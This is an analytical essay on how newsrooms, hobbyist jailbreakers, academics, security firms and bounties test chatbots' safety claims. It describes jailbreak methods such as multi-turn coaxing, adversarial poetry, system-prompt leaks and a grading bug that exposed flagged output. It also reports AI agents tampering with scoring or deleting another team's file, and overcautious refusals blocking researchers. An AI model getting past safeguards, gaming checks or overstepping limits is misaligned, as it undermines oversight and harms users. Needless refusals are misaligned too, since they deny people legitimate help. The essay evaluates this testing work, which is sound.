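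CNN and CCDH had their own researchers classify the answers, and CCDH wants stricter safeguards. The researchers had to judge whether giving out a publicly available address counts as help with an attack. A sceptic might use a different standard and get a figure below 100% for Perplexity. But the chatbot DeepSeek, which ended its advice on rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", would probably fail under any reasonable standard.

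Publishing the prompts would let outsiders repeat a test, but it could also help people with bad intentions. NBC News withheld its jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several models. That was surely right for a method that worked on questions about biological weapons, but it means only OpenAI and the newsroom can check the percentages. Mother Jones printed long excerpts from both sides of the conversation, so readers can at least judge for themselves how bad the answers were. Its reporter had worried about creating a roadmap for an attacker, but reasoned that anyone could already use ChatGPT in the same way.

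None of the tests provides much evidence about monitoring. The Mother Jones reporter asked OpenAI twice whether its automated review had flagged the account. The company declined to answer, which doesn't help its case, since it could easily have settled the question.

### How the companies replied

In their reported replies, the companies mostly promised improvement and didn't deny that their chatbots had given the answers. OpenAI told NBC News that asking for help with mass harm violates its usage policies, that it constantly refines its models, and that it regularly looks for vulnerabilities through events like the August challenge. It told Mother Jones that it had "a zero-tolerance policy for using our tools to assist in committing violence" and had "already strengthened our safeguards". It refused an interview and didn't answer the questions about the test.

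CNN got more varied answers, which Hart summarises. Meta said it had put a fix in place but didn't say what it was. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, which the researchers ran in November and December 2025. Character.AI said it has "prominent disclaimers" and that its characters are fictional.

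The point about new models is partly fair, because by March 2026 a parent could not tell from CNN's article how the current ChatGPT would behave. But a new model isn't necessarily safer, and either company could have checked by running the 72 requests again before replying. CCDH's researchers also wondered how Claude, the best performer, would do in a repeat, because Anthropic had since rolled back a longstanding safety pledge.

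### Ten companies at once

CCDH had earlier run a similar test on ChatGPT alone. In August 2025 its researchers posed as teenagers asking for advice and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Because the test covered only one chatbot, that share can be compared only with a perfect record of no dangerous responses or with whatever the company has promised.

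Adding nine more chatbots makes any one company's claims less important. CNN and CCDH chose products by their popularity with teenagers, so a company could not have avoided testing by making no safety claims, and one that made bold claims faced no more questions than the rest. The results also allow the chatbots to be compared with each other. ChatGPT's refusal rate of 37.5% is far below the 100% OpenAI reported, but above the 20% that Gizmodo reports for the chatbots as a group on requests from the American accounts. Perplexity and Meta AI ranked worst because of their scores, whether or not their developers had made safety claims beforehand.

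Reporters still had to choose what to lead with. CNN took its headline from DeepSeek's cheerful sign-off, although Perplexity and Meta AI had the worst scores. A striking sentence from a chatbot can become the lead of a story, just as a broken promise can, and the company has even less control over it.

### Are such stunts worth doing?

Journalists use the product as the public gets it. A developer may test its flagship model thoroughly and describe it accurately while many customers spend much of their time with a cheaper one. NBC News found a large gap between one such pair, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. CNN's conversations depended on the chatbot remembering an earlier warning sign, which a test made up of single requests would not have covered.

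The scenarios in these tests are also fairly realistic. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. This is better evidence than a reporter's test because it comes from real use, but it became public only because journalists obtained it from inside the company.

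The changes that followed, which defenders can also cite, are weaker evidence than they seem. Meta and Microsoft said they had made improvements, but a company under press scrutiny has every reason to say so. Google and OpenAI would have released new models anyway. CNN can plausibly claim, at most, that it sped up some fixes.

That could still be valuable, because companies gain by skipping the work. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, told CNN that companies face "a penalty" for testing thoroughly, because competitors may not do the same and can overtake them, according to The Daily Perspective. An embarrassing story gives companies a reason to test anyway. Comparative tests do this best, since a company that does well also gets some free advertising. CCDH used Claude's results to make its main argument, that effective safeguards exist and most companies choose not to use them.

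The main objection is that these tests reward only refusal. A chatbot that declined every question about guns, knives or school buildings would have got a perfect refusal score from CNN and CCDH, but it would have been useless to hunters, cooks and new pupils. The researchers could have checked for this by having a second set of invented teenagers ask the same final questions without the violent lead-up. A good chatbot would have refused the first group and helped the second. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of Claude's 68% came from recognising danger and how much from general caution. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse so often that they blocked health researchers.

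Critics can also say that much of the information is easy to find. Batalis made a similar point about biology, saying that published science includes detailed methods so that others can reproduce it, and that a search engine will find those methods too. This criticism is weaker for the Mother Jones test, because the expert objected to the chatbot's supportive manner as well as its practical advice, and a search engine offers only the advice.

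Published tests are also a selected sample, because a reporter who tries a chatbot for an afternoon and gets only polite refusals probably has no story. The failures that get published are therefore an unknown fraction of the attempts. Mother Jones disclosed its first, less successful conversation and its parent organisation's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but not every newsroom would mention either.

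Companies keep making promises for reporters to test. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that it said had "stronger protections" around suicide, self-harm and sexual chats. Within the week, Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) relayed sceptical coverage of it. Violence also remains a concern. On 3 December ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that a coalition of state and local prosecutors was urging AI companies to do more to stop people from planning shootings with their products.

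## Hobbyists: curiosity, status and release-day jailbreaks

Hobbyists often post jailbreaks within a day of a model's release, before most reporters or academics have a result. The best evidence on their motives suggests that most would have tried whatever the developer claimed at launch, because they enjoy it. The claims seem to matter more afterwards, when other people decide how important a jailbreak is.

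### What jailbreakers say about their motives

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had made language models misbehave on purpose. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them who else to talk to. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google staff, several academics, an artist and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some were professional red-teamers, but most did it mainly for its own sake and in their own time.

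The researchers recorded nearly 27 hours of video interviews, letting the conversations wander and asking for live demonstrations. They then tagged more than 2,000 passages and sorted the tags into themes. This method, called grounded theory, is good for discovering which motives exist but bad for measuring how common they are. Inie and colleagues therefore mostly avoid counts, using "many" for seven to 13 people and "few" for two or three.

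Participants were motivated mainly by curiosity, fun and concern about harm. One described a trance of trial and error in which he could lose an hour or two to something he hadn't meant to try. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said another. A third failed to get a fight scene between two fictional characters, had them sit in the woods and discuss their feelings instead, and liked that better. A developer's claims about its safeguards would have made little difference to him.

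Many participants also mentioned social credit. One said 100,000 people had seen a tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the Canterbury Tales, although this wasn't a jailbreak. Another hoped somebody would hire him to do this kind of work for a living.

Only one participant quoted in the paper names a developer's claim as a motive. He wanted people to see that OpenAI's models fail at once against "a clever opponent", so that neither Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, nor anyone else would believe the company had them under control. This is close to what the incentive model predicts, which is that a company's confidence makes a break more worth showing. But he stressed that he had tried only a few attacks himself, and that most of the examples in his widely read blog post came from other people. OpenAI's confidence gave him a reason to collect and publicise breaks,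 but the people who made them may have had different reasons.

Restrictions seem to motivate hobbyists more than safety claims do. One participant defined red-teaming a model as getting it to do something that its creators did *not* want, which requires a rule to break. Participants' favourite games accordingly involved trying to get a recipe for methamphetamine, ideas for crimes, or a plan for turning the world into paper clips. One of them set such challenges for friends and family. A refusal is enough to start a game like that, even if the player hasn't read the launch post.

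This is only moderately good evidence that claims don't matter. The paper prints a selection of quotes, so other participants may have mentioned companies' claims in unpublished passages. People may also prefer to say they acted out of curiosity when they partly wanted attention. The sample includes only people who shared their results openly, so it leaves out anyone who kept a jailbreak for private use. The interviews also predate developers' far more specific claims about their safeguards, which give a jailbreaker in 2026 more to react to.

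Jailbreaking was also very easy at the time. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and one experienced participant couldn't remember ever failing. In the incentive model, p was close to 1 and c was tiny, or even negative for people who enjoyed the attempt. A tester then needs hardly any A, so a boast from the developer adds little. Jailbreaking is now harder for the best-defended subjects. The AI Security Institute's expert needed seven hours to get past one model's biology safeguards, which is a long time to spend for fun. Attention may therefore matter more now to anyone who attacks those safeguards, though people who only want to play can ask about a less protected subject.

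Several participants doubted that the most publicised outputs were the most harmful. One said it was commercially important for a customer service chatbot not to be offensive, but was less convinced that it mattered beyond that. The participants worried more about misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on software built on language models, which are harder to show in a screenshot than a rude answer or a drug recipe.

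### Pliny the Liberator and the release-day post

The best-known jailbreaker posts anonymously as Pliny the Liberator. According to *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a blog post about his career, OpenAI launched GPT-4o at 10:30 a.m. on 13 May 2024, and Pliny had jailbroken it by 2:29 p.m. He said he had extracted plans for nuclear weapons, methamphetamine recipes and restricted medical advice. He has more than 100,000 followers on X, and his rewards include a place on TIME magazine's 2025 list of influential people in AI and a grant from the investor Marc Andreessen.

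According to the blog post, he has since done the same to every major model. That record is based on announcements, and a jailbreaker who fails on release day has little reason to post about it. The announcements also don't show how many attempts each result took, or whether the nuclear plans would have helped someone build a weapon.

OpenAI gave Pliny a new target on 5 August 2025, when it released two models that anyone could download (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). The next day he wrote "OPENAI: PWNED" (gamers' slang for "thoroughly beaten") and "GPT-OSS: LIBERATED", and listed what he said he had obtained: "Meth, Molotov, VX, malware." VX is a nerve agent. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reproduces the post.

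One of OpenAI's two main safety claims about these models was that they resisted jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini on standard tests. Pliny's examples don't contradict this claim, because it was only comparative and o4-mini was easy to jailbreak too. NBC News's jailbreak later worked almost as often on o4-mini as on the downloadable models, so OpenAI's comparison was roughly right, at least against that method.

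The other claim was more ambitious and didn't depend on refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* states that the larger model, as released, fell below the company's "High" capability thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks. OpenAI's researchers had also trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Eric Wallace, who worked on this, wrote that this version did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that was itself below "High", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. OpenAI had assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and had tried to measure how dangerous the model would be without them. To challenge that, Pliny would have had to show that the answer about VX gave real uplift, which the post doesn't attempt to do.

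The launch claims seem to have had little influence on what he chose to show. VX and malware fall within the areas OpenAI had tested, but methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails don't. Methamphetamine had been on the list of games in the interviews two and a half years earlier and in the GPT-4o post in 2024, so he probably included it out of tradition. Readers recognise it immediately, and they don't need to know OpenAI's risk categories to see that the model should have refused.

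The connection to OpenAI's safety claim came from the press. Dataconomy set the post beside OpenAI's statements about its jailbreak tests, which made the result look like a rebuttal. Dataconomy also noted that OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the models, and that Pliny had published his findings instead of submitting them privately. He may not have given up much money by doing so, since getting a drug recipe out of a chatbot was no longer a new risk.

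### "Liberating" Fable 5

Anthropic made much stronger claims when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It called the model safe for general use, reported that its bug bounty had turned up no universal jailbreak, and explained how its main defence works. In the launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead, and the user gets a notice.

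The next day Pliny announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that he posted screenshots of what he said were its answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. The website HEAL Security described this as a defeat of the classifiers and focused on the cybersecurity answers in its headline, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*. A stack exploit is code that attacks a program through a common kind of memory error.

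Pliny the Liberator also published what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. In *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, he described it as "a WHOPPING ~120,000 characters". The text opens with a rule about formatting voice notes and some information about Anthropic's products. SecurityWeek says it also covers the model's personality and tone, when the model should refuse, and how the classifiers and the fallback work. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic has not confirmed that the text is genuine.

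Even a genuine system prompt would be weak evidence of a jailbreak. The classifiers are separate systems, so reading the model's instructions doesn't switch them off, although it might help an attacker plan. The prompt works very well as a trophy, though, because it is long, it looks secret, anybody can read it, and publishing it is much less dangerous than publishing a recipe for a nerve agent.

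Anthropic told SecurityWeek that none of this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. According to the company, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused in conversation, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. After examining the posted examples, Anthropic said that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said it had also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

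The point about the wrong model is plausible because Opus 4.8 can answer a forbidden chemistry question put to Fable 5, and a screenshot needn't include the notice of this fallback. However, SecurityWeek doesn't report which model Anthropic thought had written the answers. The range of topics also weakens Pliny's case. Psychological manipulation is not among the subjects Anthropic said would trigger the fallback, so an answer about it shows at most that the model's own refusals failed.

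But Anthropic more or less conceded that a skilled user could talk the model out of its refusals within a day of launch, and customers who had read that Fable 5 was safe for general use may not have expected that. The company's defence rests on its classifiers, and the evidence that they held comes from its review of its own traffic. Pliny's evidence is no easier to check, because his screenshots are his own account and don't show how often the model refused before it answered. An outside chemist and a security researcher with the full transcripts could have settled much of the disagreement about uplift.

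The launch claims influenced this argument far more than the one about OpenAI's downloadable models. Anthropic had said publicly that the classifiers were its strongest protection, so it could reply that Pliny had beaten something else. The claims also raised the stakes, because a complete break of Fable 5 would have given the public something close to the restricted Mythos 5. A few screenshots about explosives fall well short of that, but the link to Mythos 5 made them interesting to people who would have ignored another methamphetamine recipe.

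Some readers treated the jailbreak as established. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos Preview, with guardrails to stop people using it for cyberattacks, and said that restriction "was bypassed within days." One commenter on the site compared Pliny to the philosopher Diogenes and credited him with "holy mischief". Academic authors rarely get this kind of praise, and it could make someone want to be the first to jailbreak a model on release day.

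### The jailbreak he kept to himself

The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June. Anthropic's account of what came before the order cites the Amazon researchers' report, not Pliny's posts. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* later reported that the restrictions had ended, but that OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were working with the government on how to handle future releases. Jailbreakers could now reasonably worry that a successful jailbreak would make them lose access to the model.

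In July Pliny announced that he had a jailbreak for all the major models and would not publish it. He said he feared more model bans.

The incentive model from the Oracle and GPT-2 cases has no place for this worry, but it is easy to add. Let D be what the tester loses if the government or the developer withdraws the model after a break. The expected return from testing and publishing becomes

p(A + B − D) − c

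When D is larger than A + B, a tester who succeeds is better off keeping quiet. Suppose publishing a break would bring a tester attention worth 30 and no money, but he would lose the model, which he values at 40. Publishing would leave him 10 worse off. If he announced the break without showing it, he might still get attention worth 10 and keep the model. Strong danger claims probably raise both A and D, because they make a break more impressive and give a government more reason to act on it.

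This is only one person's stated reason, and a flattering one. Someone who says he can break every major model but must hold back for the public good gets credit for both skill and restraint, and nobody can prove him wrong. If the fear was sincere, it left people outside the companies knowing less about the safeguards just when governments had started to base decisions on them. Developers also couldn't fix any weakness he had found unless he told them privately.

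He kept posting on release days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and within hours he had published what he said was its system prompt, according to Penligent's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*. It had more than 270,000 characters, over twice the length of the June text. Of the things he could publish, a system prompt is probably the least likely to get a model banned, since it contains instructions for a chatbot and no help with weapons. He may have chosen it for that reason, or because he had it ready first.

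## Academics and security firms: publishing against a stated defence

Academics and security firms publish jailbreaks under their own names and usually say something about how they scored them, which makes their results easier to judge than a hobbyist's screenshots. They also have a professional interest in beating a defence that someone has called secure.

### Defences that fail their second test

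Researchers were testing each other's defences in image recognition long before chatbots. They found that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, could make a system mistake one object for another. Others then published defences and reported a low attack success rate for each, meaning the share of altered pictures that fooled the system. Someone would then design an attack for a specific defence, and its rate would rise sharply.

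These contests at least had clear rules. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a typical one. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%, and wins if the system picks the wrong label, so anybody can check who won. Even so, the problem of defending against such attacks remains largely unsolved, and many defenders still test their defences poorly.

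*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, advised defenders to state a precise threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker may do, and how much the attacker knows about the defence. Other people can then refute the defender's claim. If a defender says only that a system resists attacks, they can always reply that a successful attack wasn't the kind they had in mind.

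The cycle has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of them, but were above 90% for most of the 12 in the re-test.

This cycle rewards defenders for weak testing. Suppose one team spends a day trying old attacks on its new defence and reports an attack success rate of 1%, while another spends a month looking for new attacks and reports 30%. The first team's paper looks better, even though the second team's defence may well be stronger. Researchers who re-test these defences have the opposite incentive, because raising the rate from 1% to 95% makes a better paper than raising it from 30% to 95%.

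Attack success rates are also harder to measure for language models than for images. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers commonly use another AI model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, which inflates the attacker's score. A defender can get a nearly perfect score by filtering answers with a system that resembles the judge, since the two tend to miss the same harmful answers. As in the newsrooms' tests, a model that refuses everything also gets an excellent score.

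Companies make matters worse by changing their closed models without announcing it. An outsider who can't reproduce a published break doesn't know whether the original result was wrong or the company has fixed the problem. Two of the four authors who make this complaint, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic, whose models are closed, so the complaint is unlikely to serve their employer's interests.

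### Is another jailbreak paper worth writing?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rando argues that academics write too many jailbreak papers. He complains that jailbreaks have become "a new ImageNet competition", after the contest in which research teams tried to label pictures more accurately. He argues that raising an attack's success rate by 5% on a model that everyone knows to be weak teaches nobody anything. As evidence, he points out that researchers still measure robustness with one of the early automated attacks and ignore its slightly improved successors. He also sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets around the latest patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

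His first requirement for a good paper is that it target a model or defence that somebody says is robust, using requests that break the policy it was trained to enforce. This makes seeking out safety claims a professional norm. The rule is sensible, since a break refutes something only if somebody has made a claim. Unfortunately, it also makes a developer that promises nothing a poor research subject, even if millions of people use its chatbot.

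Rando's essay includes a reply from colleagues that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer those people to work on more promising problems. Another reply is that commercial systems are becoming harder to break. He accepts this too, but mostly credits the many hidden components around the models, and adds that people have still broken every system.

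A better reply is that repeated failures keep claims honest, because a defender who expects a hostile re-test has a reason to test harder before publishing. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls for stronger attacks so that claims of robustness become convincing. Its results suggest that the threat of a re-test hasn't worked very well so far. Carlini's advice was six years old when the paper appeared, yet most of the 12 defences had been published with attack success rates near zero. Without the re-test, though, readers might still believe those rates.

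Such re-tests already meet Rando's standard because they target stated defences. The dispute is about papers on models that nobody calls secure, and he is mostly right about those. I would make an exception for the same kind of test repeated over the years, such as the AI Security Institute's jailbreak timings, because a trend can be informative even when no single break is.

### Breaking safeguards with verse

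Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and tried them on 25 models in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, an Italian study that attracted both reporters and researchers. Their hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time against some companies' models. Poems that an AI system had converted from prose succeeded about 43% of the time, substantially more often than the prose originals. The lower figure is arguably more useful, because the researchers had picked the hand-written poems, whereas the converted poems can be compared with prose.

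The word "universal" in the title means that the technique works across many models and kinds of harm, including weapons, hacking and manipulation, not that every poem works. On average 38% of the hand-written poems failed, so the technique might well have fallen short of the ten out of ten that Anthropic's first classifier bounty required.

The Italian team found that verse worked against models from many companies with different approaches to safety training, which makes the result worth knowing even if a strict reader of Rando's essay might dismiss it as a new form of an old weakness. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up from December, connects the result to earlier work showing that safeguards struggle to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar styles. It also cites coverage in The Guardian, Futurism and Literary Hub, all within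 weeks of the original paper. The New York Times was still leading with the poems in May 2026, by which time the count had reached 31 systems.

Anyone can understand the idea of fooling a computer with a poem, so the study would have attracted interest even without a boastful developer. In the New York Times article, which The Star reprinted, Anthropic responded that Claude has many layers of protection and "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is a fair point about monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the model answered.

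Seven of the ten authors list DEXAI, an Italian AI company, as an affiliation, and most of them also list a university.

### GPT-5 in 24 hours

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a new safety training method called "safe-completion", which teaches a model to keep harmful content out of its answers instead of simply deciding whether to refuse. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, OpenAI said that the method made answers safer and more helpful, that GPT-5 handled malicious prompts better than its earlier model o3, and that red-teaming had taken about 5,000 hours. Within a day, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5.

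NeuralTrust, which sells security software for companies' AI systems, got GPT-5 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail after three messages. Tenable, which sells tools for finding weaknesses in computer networks, did the same after four. Both firms counted one set of instructions as a success. That proves GPT-5 could be jailbroken, but OpenAI hadn't claimed at launch that this was impossible. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on a standard academic jailbreak test, so it wasn't claiming an improvement there. Molotov cocktails are also a poor measure of uplift, since the recipe is widely known.

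The 24-hour figure counts from OpenAI's release of the model, so it mostly shows how quickly the firms got to work rather than how weak the safeguards were. NeuralTrust also used a technique it already had, and it had broken Grok 4 within two days, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*. It would therefore probably have tried GPT-5 whatever OpenAI had said about safety, since a famous new model is enough of a target for a firm with a product to sell.

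SPLX, a startup with an AI security platform, ran a larger test of more than 1,000 attack scenarios and drew a harsher conclusion, calling the raw model "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". Without a system prompt, GPT-5 scored 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for "business alignment", where higher is better. With a basic safety prompt, the scores rose to 43.4%, 57.1% and 43%.

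The first set of scores is less damning than it looks, because a model can hardly stay aligned with a business it hasn't been told about, and companies normally write a system prompt before they release a chatbot to customers. The second set is more worrying, since GPT-5 still failed about half the tests. That result also serves SPLX's commercial interests well, because a customer who reads that a simple prompt helps a lot, but not enough, may want to buy something better.

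SPLX's most relevant finding, which got less attention, was that the older GPT-4o was more robust when put through its tests. This conflicts with OpenAI's claim that the two models performed about equally against jailbreaks, at least for the attacks SPLX chose. OpenAI didn't address the finding in its reply to SC Media. A spokesperson said the company was "continually improving safeguards that make our models more robust against exploits like jailbreaks".

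### Cisco's 88%

The networking company Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI systems, and its researchers test other companies' models. In July 2026 they got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five messages, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Attack success rates "hit 88%", according to the article's headline.

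That number almost certainly has little to do with biological weapons. It matches a result in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report Cisco had published two months earlier. Success rates in longer conversations ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% across the 15 models tested. Those tests covered many topics. In the single-message tests, the models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A reader of the headline could easily conclude that some chatbot helps with biological weapons nearly nine times out of ten, which Cisco hadn't shown.

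The May report itself is much more careful. Conley and Chang tested each model with 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the single prompts and 11.16% of the conversational attacks. The corresponding failure rates were 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Conley and Chang conclude that companies shouldn't rely on single-prompt scores, the usual figure in safety benchmarks, because real attackers don't give up after one message.

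Their advice is sound, but persistence can't explain all of the difference. The three Amazon models in the study resisted attacks better in conversations, one of them by almost 35 percentage points. An attacker who may send several messages can stop after the first, so extra messages alone should never lower the success rate. The two tests must have differed in other ways, such as what the attackers asked for or which techniques they used. Such differences may also explain some of Gemini's increase.

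The exact ranking is also uncertain. If Cisco divided the attacks evenly, each model faced about 466, spread over fewer than 100 conversations. That is plenty to distinguish Claude Opus 4.5 from Gemini 3 Pro, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, at 7.89%, may have beaten Claude by chance. Cisco acknowledges that it tested the models without the filters and system prompts a finished product would have, so its figures don't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude would fail for an ordinary user.

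OpenAI had rated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, which made the biology results more alarming because readers had reason to think that a leaked answer might matter. How much it mattered depends on uplift, which a count of successful conversations doesn't measure. Constantin's article includes no reply from the developers to Cisco's findings. It also reports a case of over-blocking, in which Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

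### Comparisons that don't wait for a claim

Some testers run the same tests on every important model, whatever its developer has said. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) listed eight models' scores on a safety benchmark from Stanford University. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.93 out of 1, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.90, while Grok 4 scored 0.40. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on "system and operational risks", whereas SPLX had given it 2.4% for security three months earlier.

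Both results can be right, because SPLX chose attacks it expected to break models, while Stanford's benchmark covers a wide range of risks and presumably uses gentler requests. A company could honestly quote Stanford's number in a launch post, and a security firm could quote SPLX's in a sales pitch. Stanford's score is still more useful for choosing between models, because Stanford ran the same test on all eight.

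Gray Swan, the security startup run by Matt Fredrikson, launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. If it does, good results will appear alongside bad ones, which rarely happens when a firm publishes only its successful jailbreaks.

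*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system or crossing a boundary to finish the job. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but 0.8% probably represents only a handful of runs, so Astra's exact position at the top means little.

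Most of these tasks would not interest jailbreakers, because they don't involve trying to make the agent misbehave. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the reason for measuring them in its headline: an agent that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when more is. That is plausible, but the cheating rate on these tasks doesn't show how often agents cheat when the stakes are higher. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures cheating, using an automated monitor that reads through what each model did. It warns that the monitor may miss cases, so its figures are lower bounds.

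The tracker's figures for weapons safeguards also need careful reading, because they cover a single attempt and attackers can try again. For questions about biological weapons, Gray Swan reports that one jailbreak attempt has a 2.9% chance of succeeding against Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 47% against Neon. They aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, and a developer may ban the account before the tenth attempt.

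Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this means outsiders can't check the scoring. The company also sells AI security and has worked with OpenAI, whose model leads the cheating table. That is a good reason to want a second tracker from somebody else, though it isn't evidence of bias. Like the gentle tests in defence papers, a standing test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it will miss whatever a determined attacker invents next. Gray Swan tries to address this by collecting new attacks through public competitions.

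Those competitions hide the names of the models, so testers can't easily choose a target based on its developer's claims. Gray Swan (2025) reports that in a competition it ran with the AI Security Institute in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models and succeeded about 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. That rate counts every attempt, including those that nobody would have posted about.

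## Contests and bounties in which the developer sets the test

Unlike Gray Swan, a developer that runs its own contest names the model, publishes a claim about it and pays people to prove the claim wrong. The developer also writes the questions, decides what counts as an answer and grades the entries. Anthropic ran two such tests on its first Constitutional Classifiers and published enough about both to show how much the results depended on those choices.

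### The bounty nobody won

Anthropic ran the first test with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other firms. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Participants had two months to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the reported method got the model to answer. Of those invited, 183 were active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 queries and setting off the classifiers at least three times.

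An AI grader accepted an answer if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants sent in 113 reports. Nine answered more than six questions, none answered all ten, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. When Anthropic required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five questions.

Anthropic concluded that over 3,000 hours of work had produced no universal jailbreak. That is a cautious figure, since Anthropic's estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject, so a jailbreak that got answers to nine questions out of ten would arguably have met that definition but failed the bounty's test.

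Anthropic also excluded one report that did seem to answer everything. A programming error had let participants see up to 128 tokens (very roughly 100 words) after a classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, and Anthropic blamed the error, not the classifiers. That distinction is fair in a paper about classifiers, but it makes no difference to an attacker. A year later Anthropic wrote that such bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and that even perfect classifiers don't work if the software around them is faulty.

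The prototype was also far from a usable product because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A system that refuses that much will naturally stop a lot of attacks.

### Eight levels in seven days

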